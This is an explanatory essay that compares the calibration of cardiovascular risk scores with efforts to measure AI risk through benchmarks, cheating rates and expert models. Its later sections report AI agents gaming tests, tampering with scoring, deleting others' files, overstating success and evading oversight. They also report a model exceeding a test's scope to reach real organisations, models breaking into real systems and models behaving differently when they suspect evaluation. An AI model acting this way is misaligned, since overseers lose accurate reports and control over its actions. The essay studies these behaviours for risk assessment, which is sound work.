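Some summaries match the new risk thresholds to the wrong old ones. Epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) describes the new 3% as roughly equivalent to the former 7.5%, but in the guideline, 3% corresponds to the former 5%, and 5% to the former 7.5%. The mistake matters because, according to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, a statin is reasonable between 3% and 5% after a discussion with the patient, and recommended from 5% upwards.

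The 3% figure comes from trials. A moderate dose of a statin cuts cardiovascular events by about 35%, so in a group with a ten-year risk of 3% it prevents one event for roughly every 95 people treated. Treating about that many people for ten years also causes one new case of diabetes. Above 3%, the drug prevents more events than it causes cases of diabetes. Blumenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the two outcomes aren't equally serious, so this is a fairly cautious threshold.

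The 2013 panel could have chosen 3% on the same grounds, but it chose 5% because it suspected that the equations overestimated risk. The threshold fell to 3% in 2026, but both thresholds are meant to identify people whose true risk is about 3%. They also select similar numbers of people. Among the 70 million Americans aged 40 to 75 whose treatment depends on their estimated risk, 26 million have a risk of 5% or more under the old equations, and 25 million have a risk of 3% or more under PREVENT.

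The next threshold up matches the lower scores less closely. Reducing 7.5% by 40% to 50% gives about 3.8% to 4.5%, which is below the new 5% threshold, so some people near the old threshold no longer reach the level at which doctors recommend a statin. In the survey data that Spitz and colleagues used, 32.7% of adults were at intermediate or high risk under the old score and thresholds, compared with 28.6% under the new ones. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* also found a small drop in statin recommendations when doctors don't fully consider other risk factors.

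Yet Spitz and colleagues found that the guideline as a whole increases eligibility from 39.8% to 54.3% of adults aged 30 to 79, or 11.2 million more people. About two-thirds of the newly eligible people qualify only through a new rule, which covers adults under 60 whose ten-year risk is low but whose thirty-year risk is at least 10%. In one document, the panel corrected the score, adjusted the thresholds to suit it, and widened the group of people who should be treated. A 45-year-old who was first offered a statin in 2026 only because the rules had changed might reasonably think that his health had got worse.

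### A score that didn't fit

Lindbohm and colleagues measured what miscalibration does to a group of patients. The calculator that they revised for their London civil servants was the Pooled Cohort Equations, which had ranked these people well despite overestimating their risk. They reported how many people each version put at high risk (7.5% or more):

| Group and examination | Original calculator | Revised calculator |
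|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 1991–93 | 21% | 7% |
| Everyone, 2012–13 | 85% | 43% |
| Men, 2012–13 | 95% | 47% |
| Women, 2012–13 | 60% | 32% |

At the first of these examinations, the original calculator put 1,471 people over the threshold, and the revised one put 459 over it. About a thousand people would have qualified for a discussion about statins because of an error in the score. By the last examination, the original calculator was almost useless for men because it put nearly all of them in the same category.

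The researchers found the error by comparing the calculator's predictions with the heart attacks and strokes that people later had. Seeing these people more often would not have exposed it, because the original calculator would have overestimated their risk at every visit, and a rising estimate would have looked like the normal effect of ageing.

The study attributes the overestimate to the healthy-worker effect, the tendency of people with jobs to be healthier than the general population. On that explanation, the score doesn't fit a new population, and it may not have drifted over time. Either problem gives the patient the same wrong number, but the two need different repairs. One correction may be enough if the score is wrong by a constant amount in one group, but a growing error has to be corrected repeatedly.

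Risk scores often predict poorly for people outside the group they were developed on. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 cardiovascular models on new patients. The median C-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64, although about a third of the drop was because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank by risk. Khan and colleagues cite a review of 1,382 cardiovascular disease models, 58% of which had never been tested on outside data.

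### Why scores drift

EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is one of the best-documented cases of a risk score going out of date. Van Calster and colleagues report figures from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% while the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%. The score overestimated deaths by a factor of 1.4 at the start and 2.7 at the end.

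Two trends had widened the gap between predicted and actual risk. Patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores. Meanwhile, surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved, which lowered the true risk at any given score. These improvements may also have contributed to the change in patients, by making surgeons more willing to operate on people they would once have turned away.

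Throughout the decade, EuroSCORE's C-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. Anyone who checked only whether the score still ranked patients well would have found nothing wrong.

EuroSCORE II, the successor to the original EuroSCORE, came out in 2012. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* tested it on 103,404 operations, grouped into three-month periods. Observed deaths ranged from 50% to 95% of the number predicted, so the new score also overestimated risk, by an amount that varied a good deal between quarters.

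How quickly a risk score goes out of date depends partly on the statistical method used. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which hospital patients would develop sudden kidney damage. They fitted the models to 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years, during which the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. All seven models kept their ability to rank patients by risk but overestimated that risk. The error grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and neural network models, which can capture more complicated patterns. The growing error was strongly linked to changes in the rate of kidney injury.

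Changes in measurement can also spoil a score. Van Calster and colleagues point out that measuring patients more carefully can make predictions worse, because researchers estimated the score's weights from cruder measurements. An AI risk score based on old evaluation results would have the same problem if testers became better at elicitation. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems already in use in hospitals, found that loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing or late input data than with changes in the patients. Calibration also deteriorated earlier and more than ranking did.

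### When treatment prevents the predicted events

A score can become inaccurate because people act on it. Suppose a score correctly gives 1,000 untreated people a 22% risk, so that 220 of them would have an event. Their doctors prescribe a drug that prevents a quarter of events, so only 165 people have one. The score now appears to overestimate risk, since the observed rate was 16.5% rather than 22%.

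Adjusting the score to match would harm patients. The same kind of patient would now get an estimate of 16.5%, below the 20% threshold, so doctors would stop prescribing the drug and events would go back up to 220. The original score correctly estimated the risk without treatment, which is what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to treat.

Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug. PREVENT partly addresses this by including statins and blood pressure drugs among its inputs, so that it can give treated and untreated people different estimates. But some people who take no drugs when researchers first measure them will start during the next ten years, and the heart attacks they avoid will lower the estimate for everyone with similar risk factors. Statins are common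 enough for this to matter, since about 28 million of the 133 million Americans aged 40 to 75 already take one.

The scores probably cause only a little of this effect, since in the randomised trials they changed treatment for just five or six patients in every hundred. The general spread of preventive drugs will have contributed more. The feedback would be stronger wherever a high score reliably led to strong action. If an AI developer added effective safeguards after every alarming evaluation, few of the predicted incidents would happen, and nobody could tell from the number of incidents alone whether the evaluations had been wrong or the safeguards had worked.

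### How to repair a score

Before repairing a score, statisticians usually check its calibration-in-the-large and its calibration slope. The first compares the average prediction with the overall event rate, and the second shows whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme in both directions. Such a score might give some patients a risk of nearly 100% when 75% of them have the event, and others nearly 0% when 25% do. Khan and colleagues describe a slope below 1 less precisely, as a sign of overprediction.

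The simplest repair changes only the baseline. In the Framingham equation, risk = 1 − S0^exp(L), this means replacing S0, the chance that an average person goes ten years without an event. Suppose S0 was 0.90 when researchers fitted a score and has since risen to 0.94. The average person's risk falls from 10% to 6%. For someone with twice the average hazard, it falls from 19% (1 − 0.90²) to 11.6% (1 − 0.94²).

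If the slope is wrong too, the statistician multiplies L by a constant. A constant below 1 brings everyone's estimate closer to the average. The last column below uses 0.8.

| Hazard compared with average | Original score | New baseline | New baseline and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.1% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Average | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Twice | 19% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Four times | 34.4% | 21.9% | 17.1% |

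Correcting the baseline and the slope doesn't change the order of the patients, so the C-statistic stays the same, but it may greatly change who qualifies for treatment. With a 20% threshold, a person needed 2.1 times the average hazard to qualify under the original score and needs 3.6 times after the baseline is corrected. Someone with four times the average hazard still qualifies then, but no longer does once the slope is also corrected.

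When the importance of the risk factors has changed, the statistician has to refit the score by estimating every weight again from new data. Lindbohm and colleagues did this with the same variables as the original calculator. Refitting can change how patients rank as well as their estimated risks. It also needs more data, because it involves estimating many numbers instead of one or two. A larger change is to build a new score, such as PREVENT, with new variables. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* recommends updating an existing score where possible, because starting again discards what earlier data showed.

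### How often to recalibrate

Approaches to keeping risk scores current vary widely. The Pooled Cohort Equations stayed in American cholesterol guidelines for about 13 years. The researchers behind QRISK, a British score, update it every year with recent data and occasionally revise it more thoroughly, as when they added risk factors to turn QRISK2 into QRISK3. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* that cardiac surgery scores need either periodic refitting or a model that updates continuously.

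Updating a risk score can make it slightly worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* compared several updating methods on simulated patients. When the event rate was rising or falling, a score that was never updated moved further from the truth at each step, while all the updating methods kept it close. When the event rate was constant, the updated scores were slightly less well calibrated than the original. Each update fits the score to the latest outcomes, including their chance variation, much as a doctor who tests a patient too often ends up reacting to noise.

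That is a reason to update a model when there is evidence of drift. Davis and colleagues recommend responding to periods of rapid change rather than relying only on annual or twice-yearly updates. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system that did this while predicting whether hospital patients with COVID-19 would survive for 28 days, when treatments and patients were changing quickly. The system checked its calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeated the check after every 500 more, and updated the model if the error exceeded a set limit. The models stayed well calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic.

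The researchers could do this because they learned each patient's outcome within a month. A ten-year prediction takes ten years to check in full, so nobody will know until 2033 how accurate PREVENT's estimates were for people who used it when it came out in 2023. Statisticians can get an earlier indication by comparing one year's events with the number the score implies for that year, but they need far more people. Van Calster and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, testing a score on at least 100 to 200 events. At a ten-year risk of 6%, about 1,700 people will produce 100 events in ten years, but it takes roughly 16,000 people to produce that many in one year.

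Recalibration depends on a steady supply of observed outcomes. Someone has to define the event, record it the same way each year, look for it among people with low scores as well as high ones, and know who received treatment. Hospital records and death registers routinely provide most of this information for heart disease, but records of harm from AI systems are much sparser.

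## Is there a calibrated risk score for an AI system?

Nobody appears to have published a score that estimates the probability of an AI system causing a defined harm within a defined time, and then checked the estimates against what happened. Several existing measures do part of this, and the standards that doctors apply to a new cardiovascular score help show what each one lacks.

Khan and colleagues set out standards for risk scores on behalf of the American Heart Association. Researchers developing a score should first state which decision it is for, which people it applies to, what event it predicts and over what period. They need inputs that others can measure reliably and events that others can identify accurately. They must then show good discrimination and calibration, first in their own data and then, with the formula unchanged, in a different group. Even a score that meets these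 standards has no clinical use unless the result can change what a doctor does.

Identifying events accurately is difficult. The Pooled Cohort Equations and PREVENT exclude operations to reopen or bypass narrowed arteries from the events they predict, because rates of these operations vary greatly across the United States. Otherwise the scores would partly have predicted the habits of local doctors. Counts of AI incidents have a similar weakness, because they depend on how closely people watch the systems and how willing companies are to report what they see.

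The main candidates for an AI risk score compare as follows, going by published work. (Some organisations also score developers' safety policies, but that is a grade for a document.)

| Measure | Unit | Defined event and period? | Compared with real harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Points on an arbitrary scale | Neither | No |
| Task-length measure | Hours of skilled human work | Neither | No |
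| Rate of bad behaviour in tests | Percentage of test runs | An event in a test, no period | No |
| Quantitative risk model | Expected damage per year | Both | Only the starting point without AI |
| Developer's overall rating | A word such as "low" | Loosely | No |

### Measures of what a system can do

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known results. A simple average wouldn't work, because some benchmarks are harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them. The index's zero point and the size of one unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. A model with ten more points than another is more capable, but there is no way to convert those ten points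 into a number of cyberattacks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive unit. It times skilled people on a range of tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. The estimate comes from a curve fitted to successes and failures, which can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 0.87, an illustrative value, the model would complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks.

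URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of a report by METR, states that by May 2026 the horizon was above two days and METR's tasks could no longer measure it well. It also reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. So the measure is least reliable for the most capable models, the ones a risk score would be for.

Both measures resemble a cholesterol reading more than a Framingham score, because nobody has weighted them using records of the harm that past systems caused.

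### Risk models built from expert estimates

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has tried to estimate harm directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object to safety frameworks that only compare test results with capability thresholds. If nobody measures the risk, they argue, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, each with the same four factors:

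expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the total would be about five times as large, or $101 million. (These figures are invented.)

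Murray and colleagues first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, and had an expert review the values. To get the chance of success, they divided an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and running code there, and estimated the chance of completing each. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

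For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts gave the answers in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts to cover the other scenarios. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the range an expert had given and multiplied the values together to produce a range of possible totals.

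In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI of the time than without it. But the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models gave lower totals and narrower ranges than the humans. Multiplying the factors compounds their errors. If each of the four could be twice or half its true value, the total could be sixteen times too high or too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

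These models have the right form, since they estimate yearly damage that can be compared with a threshold, but they lack validation. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested panels of simulated experts in the same field by comparing their estimates with known benchmark results and human experts' judgments. This is a sensible way to check whether language models can stand in for human experts, but it can't show whether either group is right about real-world attacks.

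The estimate closest in form to a Framingham score is in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, because it gives the probability of a defined event in a defined period. GovAI asked experts how likely it was that at least one computer worm (a program that spreads by itself) would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a certain AI capability would become widely available. GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the uncertainty high.

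Even so, one year of data is hardly enough to test it. Suppose the estimates had been 6% without the capability and 18% with it. The chance of a year with no such worm would have been 94% or 82%, which is high either way. It would take about 15 years without one to make 18% look implausible, and the AI in question would be obsolete long before then.

Other industries have estimated the probability of rare disasters without waiting for them to happen. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on the Reactor Safety Study, which American nuclear regulators published in 1975. The study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures that engineers could observe, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. The same approach might work for parts of an AI risk model. For instance, researchers could check an estimate of how many attacks criminals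 attempt, even if they can't check the estimate of a catastrophe. However, the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail are much harder to list in advance, because people use it for almost anything.

Jackson and colleagues also point out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts don't agree on what qualifies. Their workshop of 22 experts ended with a list of open questions, including how to validate a model.

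### From a cheating rate to a probability of harm

Test rates are easier to obtain. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, cheat to complete ordinary work. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

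*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both had a rate of 4.1%.

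These rates don't measure how dangerous a system is, though they may be a sign of danger. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, links cheating in tests to more serious trouble. Faisal cites research by Anthropic that gives this link some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. Putting a number on the danger would require knowing how often a system gets the opportunity to cheat in real use, whether it then cheats as often as it did in the tests, how often someone catches it, and how often the uncaught cheating causes real damage.

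Suppose a company gives an agent a million tasks a year and wants to know the chance that the agent's cheating will cause at least one loss above $100,000. The calculation below uses real cheating rates, but its other inputs are hypothetical.

| Step | Assumption | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that offer a tempting shortcut | 5% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Tasks on which the agent cheats | Gray Swan's rates | 400 | 31,400 |
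| Cases that the company's checks miss | 10% | 40 | 3,140 |
| Losses above $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 missed cases | 0.04 a year | 3.14 a year |
| Chance of at least one in a year | | 4% | 96% |

The result depends heavily on the invented figures. If shortcuts and large losses were each ten times as common, the company could expect four large losses a year from GPT-6.2 Astra, more than the table's figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A test rate of 0.8% is therefore consistent with a very wide range of risks.

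The measured rates may not carry over to real use either. Gray Swan's average gives every scenario equal weight, but a company's work won't be divided that way. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, but a company that used it mostly for that kind of task would see it cheat most of the time.

A model's instructions also affect how often it cheats. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest warning, although the warnings made four models cheat more.

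Estimates of cheating also depend on who counts it and how. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, while earlier audits he cites found it in 3.4% of successful runs and in 0.3% of all logs from Cybench. The last figure is smaller partly because it counts all logs, not just successful runs. But on Kouremetis's numbers, about 15% of all runs without a warning were successes that involved cheating, which is still far more than 0.3%. Murray and colleagues use Cybench scores as an input to their risk models, so undetected cheating there could also distort their estimates of harm.

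Part of the difficulty is deciding whether a given run involved cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that evaluators usually rely on people or language models to judge this, and that both can be unreliable. It instead plants a shortcut in each task and uses software to detect whether an agent takes it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to monitor its cybersecurity tests, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% across five OpenAI and Anthropic models, as reported in *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

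Observing systems in real use might be a better starting point than testing them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. About 2% of sessions included a severe case of an agent evading oversight, and about 2% included a severe case of an agent overstating its success. With a rate per real session, the company in the example would no longer have to guess how often opportunities arise, but it would still have to find out what happened after the sessions.

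### How much a quiet record can prove

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how reassuring it is that no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. People sometimes argue from this record that AI systems must be fairly safe.

Suppose catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of r per system per year. The probability of seeing none in n system-years (ten systems in use for three years make 30) is e^(−rn). The highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing none is the rate at which that would happen 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/n.

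After 30 quiet system-years, the bound is 3/30, or 10% a year. The true rate may be far lower, but that can't be established from the record alone. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 quiet system-years, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. Developers replace models so often that few systems last long enough to add much to that total. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed a catastrophe and traced it to the AI system, which is plausible for a large explosion but less so for a theft of secrets.

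Counting sessions instead of systems gives a much larger n, but it helps less than one might hope. If a kind of harm never occurred in 8,600 sessions, the upper bound would be 3/8,600, or about 0.035% per session. At a million sessions a day, that would still allow about 350 cases daily. Sessions with the same model also aren't independent, because they all run on the same weights, so a flaw that appears in one may appear in thousands of others at once.

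Cardiovascular researchers have no such shortage of events. Gu and colleagues' British cohort had 133,038, enough that chance alone would shift the overall rate by only about half a percent of its value. They could divide people by age, sex and starting risk and still have plenty of events in most groups.

Outcomes can be counted for some AI systems, such as driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. An injury crash is fairly well defined, the cars record every mile, and they can be compared with human drivers. Injury crashes are also common enough for a few hundred million miles of driving to produce a useful estimate.

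Deaths are much rarer. If Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound on their rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average death rate on American roads. Even that much driving would barely show that the cars were less likely than human drivers to have a fatal crash. For general-purpose AI, the harms that most worry developers are rarer still, and nobody has a unit like the mile for measuring how often they occur.

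Existing collections of AI incidents can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because the total number of uses is unknown. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 reports of agent misbehavior from public posts, and a language model has classified 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the reports. If reports doubled next year, the agents might have become worse, or people might have used them twice as much or complained more often.

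### Weak tests and suspicious models

Even a perfect formula would give the wrong answer if the test results that went into it were wrong. According to OpenAI's guidance on evaluations by outside parties, a model may score too high because it saw the answers in training or cheated, or too low because it refused to attempt the task or the task was faulty.

Weak elicitation can also lower a score. Anthropic (2023) keeps a public record of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, it admitted there that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try a task many times and keeping the best attempt, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

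The number of attempts can change a result so much that a developer that tests once and one that tests 50 times could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons broke through GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2% of the time. But an attacker has no reason to stop after one try. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one break in 50 attempts would be 77% for the first model and 96% for the second. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are rough.

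The other fault is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one of its alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and on 20% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, it will cheat in about 1.8% of them. If it is suspicious in only 10% of real tasks, it will cheat on about 18% of them, ten times the rate measured in testing. Evaluators could look separately at the runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, but a set of 125 runs would include only about five, and a model may be suspicious without expressing it.

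The error could also go the other way. A model might take more risks when its situation looks simulated than when the consequences look real. Evaluators would then overestimate how badly it behaves in ordinary use. Unless they know which effect is larger, they can't correct the result by a fixed amount, as a doctor might for a patient whose blood pressure always rises in the clinic.

As tests become harder to interpret, developers rely more on judgment. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, a capability threshold that concerns a model's ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. However, it said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

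Averaging repeated measurements, as a doctor would for a borderline patient, wouldn't settle a disagreement about what the results mean. Anthropic responded by deciding to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Later that month, it adopted a new version of its framework, which calls for reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models.

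Reports of this kind can consider factors that no single test covers, such as who has access to a model and how closely the company monitors it. But their conclusions are often hard to check. According to Help Net Security, in November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. "Low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand, so no run of good or bad years would prove the rating wrong. A number would be easier to test, but if the company put the risk at 1% a year for each of its systems, ruling out a higher risk would still take 300 system-years without an incident.

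### Is a ranking enough?

The measures could still be useful without being calibrated. The Framingham score overestimated risk in Germany but ranked people adequately, and an AI test might likewise identify the more dangerous systems without giving the right probabilities. A company choosing between two agents may not need to know the exact risk of either.

This seems right for large differences. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs is unlikely to be more trustworthy in the same kind of work than one that cheats in 0.8%. In the worked example, changing the invented figures changed the number of losses, but one model remained about 78 times as risky as the other as long as the same figures applied to both.

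Small differences are less informative. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to the 8.0% that Gray Swan measured for Gemini 4 Neon, or several times lower. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best on cheating, but they were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an agent. Nobody knows how to combine a model's tendency to cheat and its resistance to hijacking into one score, the way the Framingham equation combines blood pressure and cholesterol.

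Nobody has shown that these tests rank systems by the harm they cause. Calculating a C-statistic for an AI test would require outcome data from systems that caused harm and systems that didn't. Until someone collects that data, it is a reasonable guess that a test ranks systems correctly, and the guess is better supported for tasks like those in the test than for very different ones, such as a cyberattack.

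A ranking also can't show whether the safest system on the list is safe enough. Suppose each new model cheats half as often per task as the last, but companies give it ten times as many tasks. The newest model will rank best, yet the number of cheating incidents will rise fivefold with each release.

Developers could avoid the need for a probability by setting a threshold directly on a test result, as many safety frameworks do. Doctors similarly treat very high blood pressure because of the reading alone, which is justified because trials have shown that treatment helps people with such readings. A capability threshold would have a comparable basis if someone had shown that the safeguards it triggers reduce harm. Competitions in which people try to defeat a model's safeguards provide some evidence. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, participants succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts.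 This result shows how often the safeguards fail under attack, but not how much harm they prevent.

Uncalibrated results are more useful as a reason for caution than for reassurance, because weak elicitation can hide a dangerous ability but can't make a model appear to have one. False alarms still happen. In Kouremetis's tests, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate alone would have overstated their hacking skills. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary protection, which a developer can remove once a better test is available.

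## When a new model is released, does the old assessment still count?

A patient is the same person at every visit, but a company may have replaced its AI model before the next assessment is due. Anthropic announced new Claude models on June 9, July 24, September 1, September 22 and November 9, 2026, an average of one every 38 days. Google DeepMind was faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. At Anthropic's pace, a developer that reassessed every five years would release about 48 models between assessments.

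Some of the evidence from an old assessment still applies after a new model is released. How much depends on what has changed, which is hard to judge from the model's name.

### What counts as the same system

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. In Anthropic's results for version 5.1, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents. The pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

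One product can also contain two models. At launch, Fable 5 passed questions on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack worked against the fallback model. Testers who examined only the new model's weights would have missed the part of the system where the attacks succeeded.

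A model changes throughout its training, so several sets of weights can share a name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on how the company tested that model before release, explains that Anthropic usually evaluates several snapshots taken during training. Models with different names can also be closely related. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

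To decide whether an assessment still applies, it is probably most useful to consider everything the testers examined as a whole: the weights, safeguards, tools, permissions and people with access. If any of these has changed, someone needs to work out which conclusions depended on it.

### Changes that need no release

Only a change of weights requires a new version of the model. Everything around the weights can change on any day.

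Permissions can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Without internet access, the same model couldn't have reached them. A business that lets its AI assistant browse the web or send email makes the same kind of change, and the developer may never hear about it.

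Developers also adjust their safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. Both could be true if nearly all the requests it stopped blocking were harmless. But testers can't tell from a count of blocked requests whether there are fewer false alarms or weaker protection, so they have to attack the new safeguards to find out. This adjustment came with a new model, but a developer could adjust an existing model's safeguards in the same way.

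Users and attackers change as well. People may start to trust a model with more sensitive work, and attackers share methods that get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company expects its protections against biological and chemical misuse to continue to meet its recommended standard but can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

Finally, the tests change. The AI Security Institute no longer leaves internet access on as standard in its cybersecurity tests. A later model might therefore harm no outsiders because it can't reach any, and a comparison with Mythos 5's nine runs would make it look better behaved than it is.

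Testers can also learn something new about a model that hasn't changed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, after releasing Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The early version was no more dangerous in August than in January, but anyone who had relied on its lack of known incidents now had to reassess it.

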